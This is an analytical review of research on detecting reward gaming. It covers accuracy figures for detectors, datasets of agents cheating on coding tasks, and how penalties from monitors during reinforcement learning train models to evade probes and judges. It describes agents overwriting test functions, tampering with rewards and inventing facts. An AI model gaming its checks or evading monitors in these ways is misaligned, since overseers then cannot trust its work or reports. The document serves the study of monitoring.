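Shihab and colleagues labelled the remaining 13,091 episodes automatically, counting an episode as gaming if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and use these labels only to explore patterns. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever at least three detectors flagged an episode would have perfect precision and recall on these labels, however bad the detectors were. A single detector's measured accuracy would also be inflated, because its own flags help decide the labels.

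The votes aren't independent, because the specification-gaming and proxy-optimisation detectors both rely on the score for the true objective. If the formula for that score leaves out something important, both can wrongly flag the same episode, which then needs only one more vote to count as gaming.

The rule also misses some gaming, because each detector targets a different category. An agent that tampers with its reward but otherwise behaves normally may set off only one or two detectors. Only one or two detectors fired in 18.3 percent of the detector-labelled episodes, or about 2,400 of the 13,091. The researchers reviewed 50 of these by hand and found that 44 percent combined several kinds of gaming, 32 percent were new kinds outside the six categories, and 24 percent were false alarms. If those proportions hold for all 2,400, the rule labelled about 1,800 gaming episodes as honest.

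That number is hard to reconcile with the experts' labels. The 1,800 episodes would be about 14 percent of the 13,091, and Shihab and colleagues report that detector consensus found gaming in 23.7 percent of the full dataset. Together these make about 38 percent, well above the experts' 21.3 percent. Perhaps many of the consensus labels are false alarms, or the people who reviewed the 50 episodes had a looser standard than the three experts. The labelled episodes may also differ from the rest in ways the study doesn't report.

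### About 20 episodes from each run

The researchers trained five algorithms in 15 environments with ten seeds each, which makes 750 training runs. The dataset therefore averages about 20 episodes per run, and the experts labelled about three of those. But according to the study, gaming mostly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, and its graphs of this extend to episode 1,000. The researchers must have kept only a small part of each run, and they don't describe how they chose it.

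The choice of which episodes to keep limits what can be measured. Keeping every fiftieth episode out of 1,000 would cover all of training, but the samples would be too far apart to trace sudden onset, in which an agent switched to gaming within 10 to 20 episodes, or to measure the delay between the start of gaming and its detection. The 2025 version reports an average delay of 12.3 episodes. Keeping 20 consecutive episodes would make these measurements possible, but only in runs where the agent started gaming during those 20.

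The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers picked the 2,156 episodes for labelling. A random sample wouldn't bias the results, but favouring flagged episodes would inflate the detectors' measured recall. Suppose there are 1,000 gaming episodes, the detectors flag 600 of them, and the experts label all the flagged ones and a tenth of the others. The labelled set would then contain 640 gaming episodes, and the detectors' recall would appear to be 94 percent when it is really 60 percent. The EvilGenie results have a similar weakness, since its reviewers concentrated on submissions that a detector had flagged.

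The study also doesn't explain how the researchers ran DQN on the four MuJoCo bodies, though it reports a rate of gaming for all 75 combinations of algorithm and environment, including these four. Standard DQN chooses from a finite list of actions, whereas these bodies take continuous forces. The researchers could have divided the range of forces into discrete levels, but they don't mention doing so.

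Outsiders could answer several of these questions if they had the data. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Shihab and colleagues describe their datasets as publicly available, but at the end of the paper they list public expert-labelled datasets as future work. In the 2026 version, they say they release the 2,156 episodes but give no link, and they promise the code only "upon acceptance".

### Label sets for language-model agents

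Researchers have since built several labelled sets of trajectories from coding and terminal agents, drawing partly on the same earlier work. Deshpande and colleagues, for example, expanded the six categories into 54 for their contrastive benchmark. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest set, with 3,632 exploit trajectories collected by telling agents to look for ways to pass a task's checks without solving the task.

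| Label set | Size | Who labelled it | Origin of the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | 2,156 episodes, 21% gaming | Three experts | Arose in training, partly in environments built to provoke it |
| Zheng and colleagues (BenchShield) | 456 trajectories, 69% gaming | Three annotators, who reviewed a proposed label | Natural and elicited |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 517 sessions, 52% gaming | Three engineers, who reviewed a model's work | Synthetic |
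| Bercovich and colleagues | 3,632 exploits and 2,352 ordinary runs | A language model, with manual spot checks | Prompted |
| Li and colleagues (HackBench) | 169 transcripts, all with gaming | Language models and human annotators | 41 natural, 128 inserted |

The BenchShield annotators had the most evidence to work with, including the transcript, the grader's source code, the task's configuration and the record of the outcome. Zheng and colleagues started from more than 31,000 public runs and selected trajectories with complete records. Whoever contributed a trajectory proposed a label, three annotators reviewed it independently, and the team then resolved any disagreements. In roughly a fifth of the exploits, the agent relied on a feature of its workspace that the grader ignored, and the annotators could judge these cases only because they had the grading records.

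These labels are also unusually detailed. The annotators divided the 314 gaming trajectories into 419 exploits and marked when each one began, when the agent first tried it and when it first succeeded. Researchers could use the labels to test whether a detector raised an alarm early enough to matter. However, detectors that read only transcripts are at a disadvantage, because some of the labels depend on facts that the transcripts don't contain. The 69 percent isn't an estimate of how often agents game their tasks, because the set is a small selection and includes exploits that someone elicited.

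A language model can label thousands of trajectories, but it may make mistakes similar to those of the judges that researchers later test against its labels. If the labelling model and the judge both accept a well-disguised exploit as honest, the test counts the judge as correct. Three of the judges that HackBench ranks also helped build its dataset. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for natural gaming. Any gaming it overlooked could not enter the set, so its measured recall may be too high. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the inserted exploits, and people examined only the cases on which the two disagreed.

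A human audit can show how far to trust such labels. The *hacktrace* audit is a good example because the annotator was not an author and the researchers released the sample and the guidelines, though the annotator used a language model to help read the code. The annotator confirmed all 30 trajectories that a rule had labelled honest, but with so small a sample, the rule could still be wrong about as many as 10 percent of such cases.

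### Natural, prompted and synthetic gaming

Natural gaming is the most relevant to a training monitor, but it can be hard to collect. When Li and colleagues prohibited reward hacking in the instructions, their agents rarely did it, and the cases were of only a few types.

Prompting agents to cheat produces far more exploits. Bercovich and colleagues ran over 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and confirmed that 331 of the tasks could be gamed. Honest trajectories to compare with the exploits are hard to find. The researchers' 2,352 ordinary runs came from agents that were not told to cheat, so a detector can score well by picking up traces of the instruction in the exploits. The researchers treat the ordinary runs as legitimate, but an agent can game a task without being told to.

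A better comparison would use the 1,216 runs in which agents received the instruction but still solved the task honestly. But 1,027 of those came from Claude Opus 4.6 and only 38 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced the most exploits, so a detector trained on this comparison could learn to recognise the model instead of the gaming. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines existing label sets into one benchmark, notes a related problem with one of its sources, whose gaming and honest trajectories can't be matched by prompt. A detector can then do well by learning which prompts go with gaming.

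Researchers who create synthetic gaming can control its type and amount, but their quality checks can make the set easier than real training data. Deshpande and colleagues ran automatic checks on each session, including one for whether the gaming could be detected at all. Three software engineers then reviewed the sessions that passed and accepted about 81 percent. They rejected sessions more often when the type of gaming was a matter of opinion. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes many of the cases a monitor would find hardest. Even so, the engineers' kappa for whether a session contained gaming was 0.776. If half the sessions contained gaming, two engineers with that kappa would agree on about 89 percent of them all.

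When researchers insert an exploit into a real transcript, as in HackBench, they know exactly which commands they added, but the labels for the rest of the transcript are less certain. If the agent had already gamed the task in a way that nobody noticed, a judge that flagged the original exploit would be scored as making a false positive, which would lower its measured precision.

### Gaming known by construction

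Some tasks have a labelling rule built in. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that counts the items in a list, while the test expects a number that is one too high. A program that follows the instructions fails, so any program that passes must have departed from them. Passing is therefore enough to label the episode without reading the transcript, even if the program used an exploit that the designers never thought of. The renamed trains that expose a memorised answer and the sensor that detects when an agent opens a forbidden file provide labels in much the same way.

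With this method, someone still has to decide what the agent should do. A programmer who finds a test that contradicts the instructions may reasonably conclude that the instructions are out of date. An agent that follows the test is clearly gaming only if the designer has told it which takes priority.

An agent also cannot pass an impossible task honestly, so researchers have to take their examples of honest passes from other tasks. Khursheed and colleagues used the original, solvable versions. A detector might then respond to signs that the task is impossible, such as an agent's complaint that a test looks wrong. It would seem accurate in the experiment but could fail on agents that game solvable tasks, where nothing prompts such a complaint.

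Planting an optional shortcut in a solvable task, as in *BAITBENCH*, avoids this problem because honest and gaming runs can come from the same task. But then the result alone doesn't show whether a run was gaming, so someone has to determine whether the agent took the shortcut. In one of the tasks, the two judges agreed on 41 cases of gaming, and in all of them the evidence was in the agent's trajectory and not directly visible in its code.

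Shihab and colleagues could have obtained labels by construction for at least one category, because they built the Tampering Test environment. They could have logged every change to the reward and compared the log with the experts' labels and the detectors' flags, but they don't report such a comparison.

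## What do the published accuracy figures show?

Without such a log, Shihab and colleagues could measure the accuracy of their six detectors only against the experts' labels on 2,156 episodes. By those labels, the detectors together have a precision of 0.784 and a recall of 0.817, meaning that about 78 percent of the episodes they flagged were gaming and they flagged about 82 percent of the gaming episodes.

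| Category | Recall | Precision | F1 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 0.871 | 0.823 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Wireheading | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| Proxy optimisation | 0.834 | 0.789 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| Objective misalignment | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Exploitation patterns | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Reward tampering | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
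| All six combined | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.808 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). A detector that flagged every one of these episodes would have an F1 of only 0.35. F1 also doesn't count true negatives, the honest episodes that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which F1 stays at 0.900 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000.

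The last column gives the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. Most detectors compute a score and flag an episode if the score is high enough, so lowering the threshold catches more gaming but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a random gaming episode scores higher than a random honest one.

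### From percentages to episodes

Shihab and colleagues don't publish the numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts, but their percentages are enough to estimate the counts closely. About 459 of the labelled episodes were gaming. A recall of 0.817 means the detectors caught 375 of them, and a precision of 0.784 means they flagged about 478 episodes in all.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
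| Gaming | 375 | 84 | 459 |
| Honest | 103 | 1,594 | 1,697 |
| Total | 478 | 1,678 | 2,156 |

The false positive rate is 103/1,697, or about 6.1 percent. The verdict is right for 91 percent of the episodes, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right for 79 percent.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all episodes that are gaming. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

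precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f],

as Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives from Bayes' rule. The next table applies this formula to 10,000 episodes, on the assumption that recall stays at 81.7 percent and the false positive rate at 6.1 percent.

| Base rate | Gaming caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
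| 50% | 4,085 | 305 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 21.3% (labelled set) | 1,740 | 480 | 78% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 408 | 580 | 41% | 0.55 |
| 2% | 163 | 598 | 21% | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 1% | 0.03 |

If 2 percent of episodes were gaming, nearly four out of five alarms would be false, even though the detectors would distinguish gaming from non-gaming episodes just as well. A rate this low is realistic. In EvilGenie, for example, reviewers confirmed gaming in only 3 percent of coding agents' submissions.

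The base rate of gaming varies widely even within the study. Gaming made up 39 percent of episodes for the A3C algorithm in Breakout, but 8 percent for SAC in HalfCheetah. A detector with the same recall and false positive rate in both cases would have a precision of about 90 percent in the first and 54 percent in the second.

The share of alarms that are false changes during a training run. Until the agent finds an exploit, every alarm is false. Shihab and colleagues found that gaming mostly emerged after episode 200. With a false positive rate of 6.1 percent, their detectors would have raised about 12 false alarms by then. The real number may be higher, because many of their false alarms came from unusual but legitimate strategies early in training.

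A stricter threshold helps only partly. In the 2025 version of the study, Shihab and colleagues estimate that raising the detectors' confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase precision to 85–90 percent and lower recall to 65–70 percent. The midpoints of those ranges imply a false positive rate of about 2.6 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, precision would still be only about 35 percent.

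### How much do the specialised detectors add?

Shihab and colleagues compared their detectors with more general methods on the same labelled episodes.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six detectors combined | 0.784 | 0.817 | 0.800 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.696 |
| Isolation forest | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.672 |
| One-class SVM | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.653 |
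| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.600 |
| Ratio threshold | 0.423 | 0.651 | 0.514 |

The method's F1 is 9.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, behavioural cloning. The paper puts the lead at 10.4 to 14.7 points and names the autoencoder as the strongest competitor, but behavioural cloning, which the 2026 version added, has a higher F1 than the autoencoder.

The lead may come from better information rather than better design. Two of the six detectors use the score for the true objective, which the autoencoder and the one-class SVM don't receive. A fairer comparison would give these general methods the true score too.

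The random forest did surprisingly poorly, scoring below methods that used no gaming labels. It was trained on the experts' labels and used features from the six detectors, so it should have been able to learn a rule about as good as the detectors' combined vote. It may have overfitted to the environments and algorithms in its training data, but Shihab and colleagues don't discuss it.

Shihab and colleagues also removed one detector at a time. F1 fell from 0.800 to 0.758 without the specification-gaming detector and to 0.759 without the proxy-optimisation detector. Removing any of the other four lowered it by only 0.004 to 0.013. They conclude that none of the detectors is redundant, but these four smaller drops are within the margin of about 0.02 that they give for each F1 score. Because all the versions judged the same episodes, a paired comparison could detect smaller differences. Baygin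 and colleagues recommend making such comparisons with McNemar's test, which uses only the episodes that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Shihab and colleagues don't include such a test.

The removals also suggest that the detectors overlap a great deal. The specification-gaming detector caught about 159 of the 183 episodes in its category. Removing it lowered overall recall only from 0.817 to 0.798, a loss of about 9 episodes, so the other detectors must have caught nearly all of those 159. The proxy-optimisation detector probably caught many of them, since it relies on the same true score. Removing both would show how much the system depends on that score, but Shihab and colleagues don't report doing so.

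Precision fell more, to 0.721, which means about 39 additional false alarms. Removing a detector probably caused more false alarms because the detectors vote, and one that doesn't flag anything counts against raising an alarm. Detectors that are more confident or have been more accurate get more weight in the vote.

### New environments

Shihab and colleagues measured their headline results on episodes from combinations of environment and algorithm that they had held out from training. The environments themselves were not new, so a detector could train on one algorithm's episodes of Breakout and be tested on another algorithm's episodes of the same game.

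In a separate experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained the detectors on one family of environments and tested them on another without adjustment. This is closer to the situation a developer faces with a new environment.

| Trained on | Tested on Atari | Tested on MuJoCo | Tested on grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Grids | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

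The paper describes the loss in F1 as 10 to 15 points. The loss is 10 to 18 points when compared with detectors trained on the test family itself, and 9 to 15 points when each result is compared with the detector's score on the family it was trained on. The second range is closer to the published one, so the paper may have used that comparison.

The best F1 in a new family, 0.72, is only slightly higher than behavioural cloning achieved in familiar environments. Most of the advantage over general methods could therefore disappear in a new environment. The general methods might also do worse there, but the study doesn't test this.

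Shihab and colleagues also chose their detection thresholds by cross-validation on the labelled episodes, testing on each part of the data in turn after training on the rest. If the reported scores come from the same parts used to choose the thresholds, they are too high. The effect is probably modest, because F1 stayed above 0.75 for all 243 combinations of settings they tried.

### How late is the alarm?

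The 2025 version reports that, in the main experiment, gaming was detected an average of 12.3 episodes after it started. The delay was 8.7 episodes in a second experiment with different reward functions and 15.2 in simulated applications. Shihab and colleagues call these delays short enough for early intervention.

A detection delay of 12 episodes matters little if the gaming emerges gradually over more than 200 episodes. But in about a quarter of cases, the agent switched to gaming within 10 to 20 episodes, so the switch could be nearly complete before the detector raises an alarm.

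The delay is also hard to interpret alongside the other figures. If the detectors caught each gaming episode with a probability of 0.817, independently of the others, they would raise the alarm after 1.2 episodes on average. A detector that flagged 6.1 percent of episodes at random would take about 16. The reported delay is much closer to 16. This may be because gaming is subtle at first or occurs in only a few episodes. Shihab and colleagues don't specify how they determined when gaming began or how they counted runs in which the detectors never flagged it.

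For reinforcement learning, the 2026 version reports an "early warning" of 2.1 checkpoints instead of the delay. In the language-model experiments, early warning means the time between the alarm and a decline that people notice. For game-playing agents, the paper doesn't define the checkpoint or the decline.

### Could all these figures be right?

Published scores constrain each other, so a reader can test whether they are consistent without the original data. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops the mathematics, and the software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) can try every possible table of correct and incorrect verdicts to see whether any gives the published scores. The checks below apply the same idea to the study by Shihab and colleagues, but they do not come from that study or from either of these works.

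The combined figures are almost exactly consistent with each other. The labelled set must contain 459 or 460 gaming episodes to match the published 21.3 percent, but no whole-number counts of verdicts then give both a precision that rounds to 0.784 and a recall that rounds to 0.817. The table above has a precision of 0.7845, which rounds to 0.785. If Shihab and colleagues cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, 376 of 460 gaming episodes caught and 103 false alarms would match both figures. Averaging over folds could also explain this small difference.

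The areas under the ROC curve, in the last column of the results, are harder to explain. An ROC curve never falls as the false positive rate increases, so once it reaches a recall of r at a false positive rate of f, it stays at r or higher. The area under it is therefore at least r(1 − f), as Sameni shows. If the detector gives only a yes-or-no flag, the area is (r + 1 − f)/2.

The table compares these values with the published areas. Every episode outside a category counts as a negative for that category. For the three rare categories, the calculation uses the largest possible number of episodes, which makes the minimum as low as possible.

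| Category | Published area | Minimum possible | Yes-or-no flag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.927 |
| Reward tampering | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.871 |
| Proxy optimisation | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.909 |
| Objective misalignment | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Exploitation patterns | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.896 |
| Wireheading | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| All six combined | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.878 |

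Four of the six categories have an area below the minimum, by 0.006 to 0.009. These gaps are smaller than the published margins for those areas (0.019 to 0.025). But the margins describe how much a score might change with different episodes, while the minimum applies to any single set of episodes.

Averaging over folds doesn't easily explain the gaps either. The average area must be at least the average recall minus the average false positive rate. For wireheading, the published area and recall would therefore require an average false positive rate of at least 1.3 percent, about three times the rate implied by the published precision. A few folds with unusually many false alarms could produce that rate, but a simpler explanation would be that the areas come from different scores or episodes than the precision and recall.

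The area of 0.808 for the combined detectors is possible but implausible. It would require the gaming episode to have the higher score in only about 18 percent of the pairs of one gaming and one honest episode to which the detectors gave the same verdict. Ordering the episodes in these pairs at random would give a higher area, 0.878.

The value exactly equals the average of the six categories' areas, so it may be that average rather than the area for the combined detectors. A figure caption in the 2025 version gives 0.863 for the combined detectors, which is much more plausible. However, this explanation doesn't account for the areas reported after removing single detectors, which are not averages of this kind.

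Reward tampering, exploitation patterns and wireheading have only about 47 labelled episodes between them, yet the study gives margins of 0.030 to 0.038 for their recall. For wireheading, a 95 percent margin of 0.030 around a recall of 0.847 would require about 550 episodes, which is more than the total number of gaming episodes in the set. If each category had about 16 episodes and a detector caught 13 of those in one category, the 95 percent interval for its recall there would run from 57 to 93 percent by Wilson's method, one of two that Baygin and colleagues apply to small samples.

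The recall values also seem to require more episodes if each was calculated from one pooled set. The smallest number of episodes that can give a recall of 0.847, after rounding, is 59. The minimum is 84 for the 0.798 reported for exploitation patterns and 103 for the 0.748 reported for reward tampering. These minimums don't apply if each value is an average over five folds, as the study's caption indicates, because averages of fractions can take many more values. Baygin and colleagues show in a constructed example that fold averages can look inconsistent when tested as if they came from one pooled set.

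Averaging wouldn't make the margins credible, though. With about 47 episodes split across three categories and five folds, each fold would have about three episodes per category. Missing one would lower the fold's recall for that category by about 33 percentage points.

A mislabelled column may explain part of the problem. The main results describe the margins as 95 percent confidence intervals, but the table of removals gives the same margins, rounded, as standard deviations for the combined detectors. If they are standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95 percent margins, they are about right for specification gaming and proxy optimisation. They are still too small for rare categories such as wireheading, where the standard error would be at least 0.05.

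The 2025 version gives the same scores without any margins. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanied the 2026 paper, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) said they had reported error bars and made clear what their results represent. They pointed to an appendix section that lists the environments, algorithms and number of random seeds but doesn't explain the margins.

Shihab and colleagues examined 50 false alarms and 50 missed episodes by hand, out of totals that must have been about 103 and 84, respectively. Of the 50 false alarms, 21 came from the objective-misalignment detector and 14 from the reward-tampering detector. Shihab and colleagues do not explain 6 of them.

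The published precision for each category also implies a number of false alarms. The objective misalignment detector caught 70 of about 86 episodes, so its precision of 0.776 implies about 20 false alarms in the entire labelled set. The reward tampering detector could have raised at most 14 false alarms, and only if there were no episodes of exploitation patterns or wireheading. The 50 examined cases would then have to include nearly every false alarm from both detectors, even though those cases were only about half of all false alarms. Perhaps Shihab and colleagues chose the cases for variety or counted alarms from individual detectors that the combined vote had overruled.

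The reward-tampering detector's published precision is 72 percent. But its threshold is the 90th percentile of scores in the training data, which would allow a precision of about 22 percent at best, as calculated earlier. The two figures could be compatible if the training episodes were much more varied than the labelled ones, or if the published figure reflects some further filtering.

The LSTM autoencoder has a milder version of this problem. Its threshold is meant to let through 90 percent of the 1,697 honest episodes, which would cause about 170 false alarms, but its published precision and recall imply only about 117.

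In a discussion of borderline cases, Shihab and colleagues mention an "overall 18% false positive rate", three times the rate implied by their main results. If it were correct, there would be about 305 false alarms and precision would be 55 percent. The 18 percent figure is probably a mistake. The detectors missed 18.3 percent of gaming episodes, so it may be the false negative rate, mislabeled. The researchers compare it with the share of borderline cases that turned out to be noise. The closest equivalent to that share in the main results is the 21.6 percent of flagged episodes that were honest.

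The 2025 version also reports that adjusting the detectors' confidence reduced their Brier score from 0.23 to 0.18. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for gaming and 0 for honest episodes, so lower is better. On the labelled set, giving every episode a 21.3 percent probability of gaming would score 0.168. Treating each verdict as a probability of 1 or 0 would score 0.087, the share of verdicts that are wrong. If the 0.18 was measured on this set, the adjusted probabilities are less informative than either. It may come from a more evenly balanced set, on which the best constant probability would score up to 0.25, but the paper doesn't identify the set.

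Baygin and colleagues caution that a failed check doesn't prove an error in the experiment, since the description of the experiment may be wrong or incomplete. Most of the mismatches here could also have arisen without an experimental error, but no single explanation covers them all, and some of the explanations would change what the published numbers mean. The figures for the two largest categories and the combined precision and recall are the easiest to accept. The areas under the curve and the scores for the rare categories deserve much less weight.

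There appears to be no published replication that could settle these questions. A replication would be hard because the paper gives no link to the labelled episodes and omits several of the detectors' settings.

### What a sound report would contain

Publishing the four counts in the table of verdicts for each category and fold would have resolved many of these doubts. A reader can use them to calculate precision, recall, F1 and the false positive rate, and can see when a category has only a handful of episodes. Baygin and colleagues also recommend stating the rule used to set the threshold, the data used to choose it and the averaging method.

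The margins should account for the similarity between episodes from the same training run. Three labelled episodes from one run contain less information than three from different runs. Baygin and colleagues handle a similar problem, repeated measurements of the same person, by resampling whole people instead of single measurements. For a training monitor, the equivalent is resampling whole runs. This would probably give wider margins than those calculated here, which treat every episode as independent.

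A developer also needs to know the detector's precision at the base rate they expect, so the study would have to measure the false positive rate accurately enough to calculate it. At a base rate of 2 percent and the reported recall, a precision of 80 percent would require a false positive rate of about 0.4 percent. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take more than 700 honest episodes, even if the detector raised no false alarms. Those episodes should include complete honest runs, especially their early stages, when legitimate behaviour varies most.

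Detection delay is most naturally measured per run. A report would give the number of runs in which gaming began, how many of those the monitor detected, how long each alarm took and how many false alarms came before it. Leaving out the runs the monitor missed would make it look faster than it is.

The most useful addition would be a file with one line for each labelled episode, giving its run, fold, expert labels, scores from the six detectors and final verdict. It would have only 2,156 lines, and anyone could use it to recalculate every accuracy figure in the main results.

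## What happens when a detector's verdict is fed back into training?

The accuracy figures for the six detectors come from finished episodes, so no verdict could change what an agent learned. A developer can also act on a detector's flags during training, in three main ways. The detector can alert a person, who may stop the run or repair the reward. The training system can drop the flagged episode so that the agent learns nothing from it (screening). Or it can keep the episode and subtract a penalty from its reward.

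### How flags put pressure on a detector

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, has the model answer the same problem several times. It compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose a program earns 3.5 points if it passes the tests and 0.5 if it fails, and loses 3 points if the detector flags it. The model writes four programs: an honest failure, an honest success, and two that game the tests. The detector flags only one of the two that game the tests. The table gives each program's reward minus the average, leaving out a rescaling step.

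| Program | Alert only | Screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails | −2.25 | −2.00 | −1.50 |
| Honest, passes | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| Gaming, flagged | +0.75 | dropped | −1.50 |
| Gaming, missed | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 |

An alert doesn't change training, so the algorithm reinforces both kinds of gaming. Screening stops the algorithm from reinforcing the flagged program but doesn't train against it. The penalty does train against the flagged program, but it also doubles the reinforcement that the missed program would get without a detector.

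If the programs the detector misses have something in common, the algorithm reinforces that too. This happens even if the model has no information about the detector beyond the rewards. A detector that was accurate before training can therefore become much less accurate as training changes the model's answers.

Alerts can create a weaker form of the same pressure. A developer who discards every run that triggers an alert, and keeps the first one that doesn't, is also selecting for gaming that the detector misses. But the developer chooses among only a few runs, whereas training for 400 steps with 256 answers per step involves 102,400 answers.

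### Penalties in practice

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how well monitors withstand this pressure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments where it learns to game its reward without being prompted to. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

- In the coding environment, the model solves programming problems for the rewards in the example above. A flaw lets a program replace the function that runs the tests.
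- In the medical environment, the model answers patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong.
- In the biography environment, the model earns points for accuracy, quality and the number of facts, but the number of facts counts double. The model learns to invent facts.

The monitors were activation probes and judge models. For the coding environment, the probe was trained on general examples of deception, and the judge had a general description of reward gaming that didn't mention the flaw. The researchers first used each monitor in the simplest way, subtracting 3 points from the score of every program it flagged.

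Most runs still ended in reward gaming. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, while those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. The models had learned to evade both kinds of monitor.

### Why accuracy beforehand predicted so little

Two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, had nearly the same accuracy on a benchmark before training (85.7 and 85.2 percent). Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4 percent of test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

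Wong and colleagues separated the effect of a monitor's accuracy from the effect of the pattern in its errors by simulating monitors. They randomly flipped some of the correct labels, so the missed cases had nothing in common for the algorithm to reinforce. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy prevented gaming and preserved performance as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

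Whether gaming pays depends on how often the monitor catches it and how often it wrongly flags honest work. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false positive rate, and p the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. The average rewards are

gaming: 3.5 − 3r

honest: 0.5 + 3p − 3f.

When gaming began to spread, about 35 percent of honest attempts succeeded. At that success rate, with a simulated monitor that is 90 percent accurate, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, while gaming earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8.

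Wong and colleagues make this comparison only for the 90 percent monitor, but their benchmark figures allow the same calculation for the others.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Gaming earns | Honesty earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
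| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The 90 percent monitor's advantage over the judge may partly reflect its much higher recall, which the accuracy figures don't show. The 70 percent monitor is better evidence that the pattern of errors matters. It gives gaming about the same advantage as the probe does, and a much larger one than the judge does, but it still did at least as well as both. This fits the researchers' conclusion that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its initial accuracy.

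Averages over all problems also don't show the difference between easy and hard ones. GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem the model never solves, honest attempts receive a reward of only 0.2 with the 90 percent monitor, while gaming receives 0.8. Honest attempts receive more reward than gaming only on problems the model solves more than a fifth of the time.

Easier training problems reduced gaming. Without a monitor, all ten runs gamed on the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20 percent of problems, but only six of ten did on the easiest, where it initially solved 49 percent. Wong and colleagues suggest that easier problems give the algorithm more correct answers to reinforce, which can delay gaming even though gaming always earns more reward on average without a monitor.

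### Too weak or too strong

A penalty can be too small to work even if the monitor is perfect. If a flag subtracts 1.5 points instead of 3, gaming still gets an average reward of 2.0 under a perfect monitor, compared with 1.55 for honesty. In the experiments, the penalty didn't reduce gaming at all when its weight or the monitor's recall was low, and the models still learned the exploit.

Raising the penalty or lowering the monitor's threshold suppressed gaming better but put more pressure on the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured the monitor's influence by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. This ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with gaming. It was much more weakly associated (a correlation of magnitude 0.24) with greater probe drift, which is the change in a probe's score when the trained model, rather than the original, reads the same answer.

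The strongest signal, a double-weighted penalty proportional to the monitor's score, also did the most damage to learning. Under this penalty, 40 percent of runs collapsed into producing almost no correct answers. Overall, only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed this way.

### When screening helps

Screening with probes prevented drift completely, but the model could still learn gaming that the probes had missed from the start. Screening with judges had no benefit.

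Even perfect labels didn't make screening reliable. When Wong and colleagues dropped every answer labelled as gaming, four of ten runs still ended in gaming. They labelled a program as gaming only if it successfully replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Some programs replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they stayed in the training data. The algorithm then reinforced replacing the tests along with the correct solution. A looser definition would have removed these programs. The researchers therefore recommend combining screening with a monitor that flags too much.

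Monitors looked more effective in an earlier benchmark that the same project published in December 2025. It used a similar coding environment but only three seeds per method and half as many training steps. With perfect labels, penalties reduced gaming to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. If the true failure rate of screening is 40 percent, three runs would show no failure about a fifth of the time.

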